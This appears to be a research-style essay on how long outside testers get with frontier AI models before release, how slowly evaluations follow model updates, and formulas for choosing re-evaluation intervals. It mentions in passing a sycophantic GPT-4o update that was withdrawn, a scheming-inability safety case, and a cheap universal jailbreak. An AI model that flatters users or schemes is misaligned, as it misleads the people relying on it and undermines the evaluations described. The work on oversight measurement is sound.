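Some developers let outside organisations test a model before its release. The testing period runs from when the testers receive a version until their testing ends. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the periods that developers and testers have made public. Most entries quote a system card or a tester's own report. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, and miclchen advises readers who need certainty to check the originals.

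| Model | Released | Tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
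| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The shortest period is AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, but this figure is one of the least certain because miclchen gives no quotation for it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also reports that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

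No testing period in the table reaches the 20 business days (four weeks) that the EU Code of Practice suggests, although four of the ten models predate the Code. GPT-5's testing period came closest. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, but its active work took about three weeks. Access has not clearly improved since then. METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

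Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks can usually find only the obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and known attacks, but they seldom have time to design new tests, build software around the model or repeat a test that went wrong. Apollo Research, for example, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

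Longer testing has a drawback besides delaying the release. Developers often keep changing a model in the last weeks before release, so testers who start 20 business days early may examine a version that differs from the released one, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. One remedy is to test an early version thoroughly and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

These figures have two main weaknesses. Many developers and testers never disclose their testing periods, and those that do may not be typical. Testers may also have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. A tester who receives a model seven days before launch may spend two of those days getting the software to run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and did at least two or three days of adversarial testing in that time.

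The recertification lag is zero if the testers' findings appear in the system card on release day, even if the testers had only three days to test the model. Judging developers by lag alone would therefore reward them for rushing the tests.

### From release to published report

Each delay starts when the developer releases the model to the public and ends when the outside evaluator publishes a separate report. METR dates its reports, so they can be matched with the models' release dates. The table also includes two reports that AISI published jointly with its US counterpart.

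| Model | Released | Evaluator | Report | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | METR | 7 August 2024 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | 20 June 2024 | METR | 30 October 2024 | 132 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | AISI | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | METR | 31 January 2025 | 101 |
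| o1 | 5 December 2024 | AISI | 18 December 2024 | 13 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | METR | 31 January 2025 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | METR | 12 February 2025 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | METR | 5 March 2025 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | METR | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 7 August 2025 | 0 |

METR published on release day only when it had tested the model beforehand. Its reports on the two DeepSeek models, which it evaluated without the company's involvement, took six to seven weeks. But the slowest report in the table came from a partnership with Anthropic, so working with the developer did not guarantee quick publication.

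The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only clear case of recertification in the table. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the model with a new version under the same name. AISI and its US counterpart published their assessment of the new version 28 days after its release, and METR published its own after 101 days. METR's report on the original version appeared on 30 October, eight days after Anthropic had reused the name for the new one.

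Most updates receive less attention. METR lists one evaluation report on GPT-4o, although OpenAI made five major updates to the model within a year. The table includes only versions that somebody chose to assess, so it makes recertification look better than it is.

Developers also publish some of their own results after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers developers' release reports for 186 models and 248 later sources from developers and outsiders. It counts evaluations of seven topics, including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers had 1,302 entries at release and 191 afterwards, so 13% of their entries came after release.

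That percentage probably understates the share of results that came late. The total of 1,302 release entries equals 186 models times seven topics, so it seems to include topics on which the developer reported nothing. By the study's count, 873 of those entries were blank, which leaves 429 with at least a vague mention of an evaluation. If all 191 later entries contain a result, about 31% of the developers' reported results came after release.

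Reuel and colleagues give dates for only a few examples. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared 18 months after the model, and information on the environmental costs of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared six to 18 months after release. The later reports tended to be more thorough than those at release, but many buyers had already chosen a model by then. The study excluded joint evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, so its results may not apply to safety testing.

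### Products without a report of their own

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more expensive product, GPT-5.4 Pro. The system card for the release covered only the Thinking model. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) found no public safety results for Pro, though they could not rule out internal tests. They had noticed the same gap with GPT-5.2 Pro after mistakenly running a biology benchmark on it instead of on the cheaper Thinking model. GPT-5.2 Pro did so well that they looked for safety results to compare with their own.

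They later added a correction saying that Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best, and that OpenAI had released such products without separate system cards since o3-pro. If so, its weights had already undergone the tests described in the Thinking model's card. But testing one answer at a time may underestimate a product that combines many. For its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested the Pro version on biology because the extra computing could raise the scores.

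Whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed recertification depends on what counts as a changed model. If only new weights count, it did not. If a new configuration also counts, as it does under the EU Code, the delay began on 5 March. Cases like this have no report date, so they are left out of the average delay, which makes it look shorter.

Mahajan and a co-author recommend that a team of one to three people prepare a standard set of existing tests and run it whenever a company releases a major model without a substantial system card. This could shorten the delay in testing for familiar risks, though not for new attacks.

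### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also take a model out of service and later allow it back. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US export-control order led the company to disable both models (The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national-security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

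It is unclear what testing, if any, took place during the withdrawal. A review can rely on documents and meetings as well as new tests. Only 11 US working days passed between the order and the decision to lift it, so any tests that began after the order had little more than half the time the EU Code suggests.

The 18 days from order to decision also don't measure a recertification lag, because they run from a government order to permission to resume service rather than from a change in the models to a published assessment. If Anthropic altered the safeguards before the models returned, its June system card no longer described the configuration on offer. If the department had publicly stated what it examined, and in which version, buyers could have judged whether the old results still applied.

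### The age of models in research papers

The largest samples come from research papers. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) analysed 1,845 papers and other publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models or tested them against a standard. Gabashvili measured the delay from the release of the newest model identifiable in each paper to the paper's first appearance online. The median delay was 474 days, and the middle half of the papers fell between 284 and 721 days. The median was 218 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, and about 505 days for journal articles.

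Gabashvili cites similar results from Kim and colleagues, who found a median delay of 14.2 months in 5,343 medical papers. The trend over time is harder to interpret. The median delay was 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. Part of the early rise was inevitable, since most of the models that researchers tested in 2023 were recent releases, which limited how long the delay could be. The source of the papers also changed. Nearly all the 2023 papers came from existing literature reviews, with a strong emphasis on health, while nearly all the 2026 papers came from new searches.

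Faster peer review would leave most of the delay between a model's release and its published evaluation in place. Gabashvili compared the model's release date with the date the journal received the manuscript for 545 journal articles. The median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Of the articles published after the developer had released a successor to the model, about 81% reached the journal when the successor was already out. However, the 299 days may include time lost to earlier rejections by other journals, and only a third of the journal articles had a receipt date.

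### Are medical researchers keeping up?

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical literature. They could calculate a lag for the 5,775 that named a model in the title or abstract. This lag also runs from the release of the newest model to publication, but they count it in quarters of a year. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

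Some increase would occur even if researchers worked at the same speed as before. When a developer stops updating a model family and researchers keep studying it, the lag grows by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if the mix of model families in the papers had stayed as it was in 2023. The lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. It actually grew by 0.329 per quarter, and

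1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%.

Researchers switched to newer model families, but not quickly enough to keep the lag between release and evaluation constant. The switch offset about 56% of the expected ageing (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%).

The result depends on how the researchers dated models when a paper named only a family, such as Claude. When they assumed that every study had used the earliest release of the family it named, the lag grew by 0.673 quarters per quarter, about twice as fast as in the main analysis.

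Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint tested one released three months earlier. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this difference to the choice of model, not the time a trial takes. They found that 62% of trials tested a model from a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials used models no older than those in other studies.

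This explanation is plausible but not established. Only 22 trials named a family still in development. A developer may also discontinue a family while a trial is running, which makes a slow trial look like a poor choice of model. The median lag for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 was one quarter, which suggests that studies were credited with recent releases within a family in the main analysis. A two-year trial of an early Claude model could then look almost as current as a preprint on the latest one.

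Half of the trial reports also omitted the version tested, so nobody can tell which later updates those results might apply to, even if the journal published them quickly.

### Distance from the best available model

Age in days is a crude measure because some successors are much better than the models they replace and others barely differ. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) instead measured the difference in ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the most capable model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

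The study identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming, and could calculate the gap for 12,668 of them. The median gap was 10.45 points. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

The calculation requires the date of the test, and only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave one. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. This assumption affects the result because the best model available at an earlier date was usually weaker.

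| Date of the test | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The gap stays above zero in every row, so the finding that papers usually test models behind the best available is solid, though the size of the gap is less certain. The figure of 3.52 doesn't rely on guessed dates, but the 746 papers may be unusual, since 28% of the medical papers gave a test date and only 5% of those on programming did. The assumed delay of 180 days is probably too short for many journal articles. Gabashvili found a median of 137 days between receipt and publication, which would leave about six weeks to finish the tests, analyse the results and write the paper. A longer assumed delay would bring the main estimate closer to 3.52.

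Part of the gap comes from model choice rather than delay, because researchers often test a cheaper model when the same developer already offers a stronger one. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers in which a stronger model of the same family was available and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. But 2,588 of these papers involved GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data were exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes it 91 days, which excludes these papers and lowers the median by about a third, to 8.54 points.

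Ambiguous model names also affect the measured gap. In 995 of the 12,643 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the most capable model was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of these papers had written only "ChatGPT", which the study counted as GPT-3.5. When the researchers instead inferred the model from the date, the overall median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01. Of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% said in the full text whether it was on.

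### Why model age is not recertification lag

Model age is usually measured from the release date, while recertification lag is measured from a change to the model. Suppose a provider releases a model on 1 January 2025 and updates its weights on 1 June 2026 without changing the name. A paper that tests the updated version appears on 1 July 2026. If the paper gives only the model's name, the model's age would appear to be 546 days, but the recertification lag is 30 days. If the paper had tested the old version, the apparent age would be the same, but the updated version would still be unassessed.

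Recertification lag ends with the first published assessment, whereas the studies of model age count every paper. If a developer published an assessment on the day of an update and other researchers wrote 20 papers about that version over the next two years, the recertification lag would be zero, but the median model age across those papers could exceed a year. Late papers can still be useful, for example when they repeat an old test or follow patients for a long time.

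A direct study would list changes and follow each one until an assessment of the changed version appeared. It would also have to include changes that nobody has assessed yet. Suppose a provider makes five updates. Evaluators publish assessments of three of them after 10, 20 and 60 days, and the other two remain unassessed after 200 days. The mean delay for the three assessed updates is 30 days, but the median for all five is 60.

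Such a study could begin with announced updates and versions that have dated names. Unannounced changes are harder to study, but researchers could measure the delay from when monitoring like that of Chauvin and colleagues detects a change. This would leave out the time before detection, and researchers might sometimes wait for an assessment of a harmless software upgrade.

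## Calculating whether a re-evaluation interval is short enough

Evaluators have to compare the delay in an assessment with how often the model changes and how soon users and attackers get access to the new version. A 30-day delay does little harm if the model changes once a year, but if it changes every week, the assessment describes a version that users can no longer reach.

### The parts of the lag

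When a model changes, someone has to notice, decide whether the change is material, test the new version and publish the result. Different policies shorten each step, and speeding up one achieves little if another takes most of the time. Suppose noticing takes 4 days, deciding 3, testing 28 and publishing 14. Noticing every change instantly would only cut the total from 49 days to 45.

Noticing a change takes no time if the provider announces it in advance. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice, in documentation they can edit at any time. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider did not keep to the promised period. Facchini wants every API response to identify the version that produced it, which would let customers date a change from their own records.

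Without such records, outsiders have to monitor the service. In their later study, Chauvin and colleagues queried 53 endpoints once a day and counted a change only if the answers had been stable for four days and then stayed different for at least four more. This rule reduces false alarms but adds four days to the lag. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so cost is hardly an obstacle. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes Stability Arena, a public website that continuously monitors endpoints and lists their past changes, so some evaluators may not need their own monitor.

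The developer and the evaluator can decide faster whether to retest if they have agreed beforehand which changes require it. A scoped certificate like Usama and Qadir's can settle part of the question by measuring whether an update stayed within the certificate's declared region. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, recommends tracking the evidence and confidence behind each assumption in a risk estimate. Evaluators can then look up which assumptions a new attack or a more capable model undermines.

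Evaluators can shorten testing by keeping their access to the model between rounds, automating the core tests, and reserving staff and computing time. They can finish before the release if they get early access to the final version.

Evaluators can publish quickly by posting a dated notice with the version, tests and scores as soon as they finish, and releasing the full report later. A contract can limit how long the developer may spend reviewing the text. Academic publication is much slower. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 research records and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the record appeared.

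### A simple model of validity

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result about AI. It extends a formula from Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, which studies how often a search engine should revisit web pages. A test result resembles the search engine's stored copy of a page, because both are accurate when made and stay accurate until the model or page changes.

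Suppose that material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day. The probability of no change within *t* days is then e^(−λ*t*). An evaluator tests a snapshot every *T* days and publishes the result *L* days after taking the snapshot. Each result is the newest one available from day *L* until day *L* + *T*, when the next result replaces it. It describes the current version only if nothing has changed since the snapshot. Averaging e^(−λ*t*) over that period gives the share of time with a valid result for the current version:

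*V* = e^(−λ*L*) × (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

The second factor is Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula, and the first accounts for the reporting delay. With a change every 30 days on average, a test every 90 days and a delay of 20 days,

*V* = e^(−20/30) × (1 − e^(−3)) / 3 ≈ 0.51 × 0.32 ≈ 16%.

For the other 84% of the time, the newest published result describes an older version or no result exists for the current one.

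Now suppose every change triggers a test whose result appears 7 days later. The current version has a valid result whenever the last change was more than 7 days ago, which is e^(−7/30) ≈ 79% of the time.

The difference between 16% and 79% overstates the trigger's effect, because the triggered regime also reports faster and runs about 12 tests a year instead of four. Cutting the delay of the quarterly tests to 7 days raises the share from 16% to 25%. Testing every 30 days, which takes as many tests as the trigger does, raises it to 50%. The remaining 29 percentage points come from testing right after each change instead of on fixed dates.

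| Average time between changes | Tests | Result appears after | Share of time with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Every 90 days | 20 days | 16% |
| 30 days | Every 90 days | 7 days | 25% |
| 30 days | Every 7 days | 20 days | 46% |
| 30 days | Every 30 days | 7 days | 50% |
| 30 days | After each change | 7 days | 79% |
| 73 days | Every 90 days | 20 days | 44% |
| 152 days | Every 90 days | 20 days | 66% |
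| 423 days | Every 90 days | 20 days | 86% |
| 423 days | Every 365 days | 20 days | 64% |

The three longer intervals between changes come from real services. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, or one every 73 days. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes at 8 of the 53 endpoints they monitored for 23 days, or one change per endpoint every 152 days if each of the 8 changed once. Their earlier study found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, or one every 423 days. The rate in that study ranged from 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. These monitors pick up harmless changes and can miss a weakened filter, so nobody yet knows the rate of material changes.

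The reporting delay limits what frequent testing can achieve. With a change every 30 days and a 20-day delay, even continuous testing would keep the share at only 51%. Reaching 80% would require results within 6.7 days, even with continuous testing. An evaluator who reported in two days could reach 80% by testing every nine days.

The share *V* treats a result that went out of date yesterday the same as one that has been wrong for months. Cho and Garcia-Molina therefore also measure age, the time since a stored copy went out of date, which is zero while the copy is still accurate. In the quarterly example the average age is

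*L* + *T*/2 − (1 − *V*)/λ = 20 + 45 − 25 = 40 days.

With a test after each change it is less than one day.

New attacks can also invalidate a result. The rates of independent random events add, a property that *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) uses for web pages. If the model changes every 30 days on average and an important new attack appears every 60, one or the other invalidates the result every 20 days on average. The quarterly regime's share then falls from 16% to 8%. A monitor that checks only the model's answers would not detect new attacks, so the trigger has to include them separately.

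### Where the assumptions fail

Real changes do not arrive at a constant random rate. If a provider updated its model exactly every 30 days, quarterly tests with a 20-day delay would be valid only 2% of the time, averaged over possible starting dates. Tests triggered by each change would still be valid 77% of the time, so they depend much less on the assumption of a constant random rate.

Other changes come in bursts. *An Empirical Framework for Evaluating Semantic Preservation Using Hugging Face* (Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian, 2025) describes an image classifier whose maker revised its repository 13 times in 10 days. During a burst like this, almost every result is out of date by the time it appears. In the quiet months afterwards, a single test can stay valid far longer than the average rate of change suggests.

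The 79% also assumes that monitoring catches every material change. If it catches only 80% of them, the share falls to 0.8 × 79% ≈ 63%, because a missed change stays untested until monitoring catches a later one. Periodic tests would find some of the missed changes earlier, which is a good reason to combine them with monitoring.

A provider may also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Query-Based Sampling of Heterogeneous CTMCs* (2023) distinguishes two definitions of freshness: outdated information becomes fresh again only after a new sample, or information is fresh whenever it matches the source. The formula for *V* uses the first definition. Under the second, an old test of the restored version would count again if the configuration was also the same.

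The assumption that a material change makes the whole result worthless is often too strict. Facchini had language models act as venture investors and compared how they treated founders of different gender, origin and university who presented the same pitch. A year after the first audit, two of the four original models were out of service and a third was no longer available through the same access route. The fourth still had its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Every model showed that preference in every round, so the first audit's finding on the direction of the bias still held, even though its estimate of the size was out of date.

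New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. On Facchini's evidence, an employer might still be able to infer from a year-old audit that a bias probably exists, but the audit would be a poor basis for calculating how many applicants the bias affects. The rate λ is therefore specific to each claim about a model, and evaluators should estimate it separately for each claim they want to renew.

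### Designing the missing study

Real delays are easiest to measure for open-weight derivatives, because Hugging Face keeps public records of them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identifies derivatives through a tag that records the parent model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models, then selected a few well-documented ones for safety tests. That selection suited their purpose, but a study of delays that used it would probably underestimate them, since people who document a model carefully are more likely to have tested it. Such a study should sample at random from the full list and state that the list omits untagged derivatives.

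The researchers would then date each change. Repository histories show when files changed but seldom record why. Of the maintenance notes that Jia and colleagues sampled, 95.6% used the general word "update" and 0.1% mentioned security. So it is safer to count a change whenever the cryptographic hash of the weights changes, and to ignore edits to the description. Researchers could treat a burst of revisions as one change, dated from the last revision, if they do so throughout.

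Providers' changelogs and outside monitoring can sometimes confirm each other's dates for changes to hosted models. One of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected matched an entry in Together AI's changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

An assessment should count only if it is dated and identifies the changed version. The researchers should also record who did it and how much effort it took. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which developers would state whether they tested safety after further training and compared it with the base model's. If developers added a date and a file hash to each entry, the checklist would supply much of the data.

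*On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar delay for 325 model families whose developers write code on GitHub and distribute the models on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some never appeared there.

Statisticians call such cases censored, which means that the event had not happened when observation ended. *CleanSurvival* (2025), a paper on preparing data of this kind, warns that discarding censored cases loses a lot of information. Suppose researchers follow ten derivatives for 180 days. Evaluators reassess one after 10 days and another after 40, and never get to the other eight. The mean delay of the completed assessments is 25 days, yet 80% of the derivatives remain unassessed. Over all ten, the average time without an assessment during the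 180 days is

(10 + 40 + 8 × 180) / 10 = 149 days.

This figure is called the restricted mean. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to measure how many steps agents take before they end an episode. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a related measure of how many strategies an attacker has to try before one works, and includes the cases in which none did. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) estimates how long models stay in use, but leaves out models whose use in research is still rising. A lag study that left out unassessed derivatives in the same way would report the 25 days.

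Usually the researchers have followed some derivatives for less time than others. The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958, allows for this. On each day with an assessment, it multiplies the share still unassessed by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number assessed that day and *n* is the number still unassessed and under observation just before. Suppose three of the eight unassessed derivatives had been online for only 30 days when the study ended. The first assessment, on day 10, reduces the unassessed share to 9/10. Just before the second, on day 40, only six derivatives are still unassessed and under observation, so the share falls to 9/10 × 5/6 = 75%.

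A derivative that its maker deletes or replaces before anyone assesses it needs its own category. It can no longer be assessed in time, so it doesn't fit ordinary censoring, which assumes that an assessment might still come.

Ten derivatives are far too few for a real study. If eight of ten were unassessed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 44% to 97%. With 250 derivatives and the same share unassessed, it would run from about 75% to 85%.

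### Counting models or counting users

Most derivatives have few users, so the share of derivatives that are unassessed can overstate the share of use that is unassessed. If the two assessed derivatives in the example accounted for 90% of downloads, only 10% of downloads after day 40 would be of unassessed models. A regulator worried about a malicious user choosing the weakest model would care more about the 80% of derivatives that are unassessed, and one worried about ordinary customers would care more about the 10% of downloads.

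Researchers could not calculate both figures from a sample of only popular derivatives. Such a sample would also make delays look shorter than they are overall, because evaluators tend to choose popular models. Researchers could instead sample 100 of the most-downloaded derivatives and 150 of the rest, then weight each group by its true size or its share of downloads. They should use a popularity ranking from soon after the change, because a favourable assessment can attract users.

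*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal weekly records, which go back to June 2020 and are more precise than the public download counts. Even these records measure how much a model is used only roughly, because a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated test may download the same model every night.

### Results for and against a regime

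One check is whether the assessment appears before the model changes again. In the example with a change every 30 days on average and a 20-day delay, it appears too late 49% of the time. A regime is working if nearly all its assessments appear while the tested version is still in use and leave people time to act on them. Some versions are too short-lived for any assessment after release. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update four days after launch, so even a report that took seven days would have come too late.

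The assessment should also appear before the first known exploit. For each changed version, researchers can record the date of the first public demonstration of a working attack and count how often the assessment came earlier. Where safeguards are weak, this may require testing before release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on Grok 4.5 at $24, and says that about fifteen minutes of searching Google can turn up the components of some successful attacks. A version without a known exploit is a censored case, and it provides little evidence if nobody has tried hard to break it.

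The third comparison is between the assessment lag and when people use the model. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) describes downloads that rise sharply at launch and flatten after several weeks. If a derivative's weekly downloads halve every week, 87.5% of them happen in the first 21 days, and an assessment on day 21 comes too late to inform most people's choice. If downloads are steady for a year, only 6% happen before day 21, so the same lag could be acceptable.

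For dangerous capabilities, a developer can justify an interval with a safety margin. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels and assumes that if a model stays under the alert threshold, no model the company develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. If the margin is 12 points on some test and scores rise by at most 3 points a month, the next result must be available within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask developers to justify how long a safety case remains valid. It points out that the developer is working to add many of the capabilities that could undermine the case, so past growth may be a poor guide to the maximum monthly rise.

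Evaluators can also test too often. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that a purely calendar-based cycle wastes effort when little has changed and is too slow when a lot has. An evaluator whose monthly retests have not changed a conclusion in two years could probably test less often, provided those tests could have found a serious problem.

### Frequent tests that miss the problem

Engineers have the same difficulty with the emergency shutdown valves in industrial plants. A full test closes the valve completely, which often means stopping production. Operators therefore add frequent partial tests, which move the valve a short way and reveal some faults but not others. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give a formula for the average probability that a fault is present and undetected. Applied to AI models, it becomes

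*U* ≈ *w* × *c* × *s*/2 + *w* × (1 − *c*) × *d*/2.

Here *w* is the number of serious new weaknesses per year, *c* the share of them that a shallow test can find, *s* the time in years between shallow tests, and *d* the time in years between deep ones. The halves appear because, on average, half an interval passes between a weakness arising at random and the next test. The approximation works only when weaknesses are rare compared with tests.

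Suppose a serious weakness arises once every five years and shallow tests can find 70% of such weaknesses, roughly what the automated search by Nasr and colleagues achieved relative to human attackers. With weekly shallow tests and one deep test a year, the probability of an undetected weakness at any time is about 0.1% + 3.0% = 3.1%. Daily shallow tests would reduce it only to 3.0%. Adding a second deep test each year would instead reduce it to 1.6%, and a better weekly test that found 90% of weaknesses would reduce it to 1.2%. If nobody ever runs a deep test, the interval between deep tests, *d*, becomes the model's whole time in service.

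The formula assumes that the developer repairs every weakness a test finds and that the share *c* stays constant. Both assumptions are optimistic for AI, since attackers move towards whatever the shallow test misses. Evaluators can roughly estimate *c* by running the shallow test on older versions whose weaknesses a deep test has already revealed. If the shallow test finds seven of ten known weaknesses, *c* is about 70% for weaknesses of those kinds.

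Deep tests take longer, so the current version has a deep-test result less of the time. If changes come every 30 days on average and a deep test's result appears 30 days after each change, the current version has a deep result 37% of the time, compared with 79% for a shallow test that takes seven days. If an evaluator publishes both percentages, buyers can see how often they would be relying on the shallow test alone.
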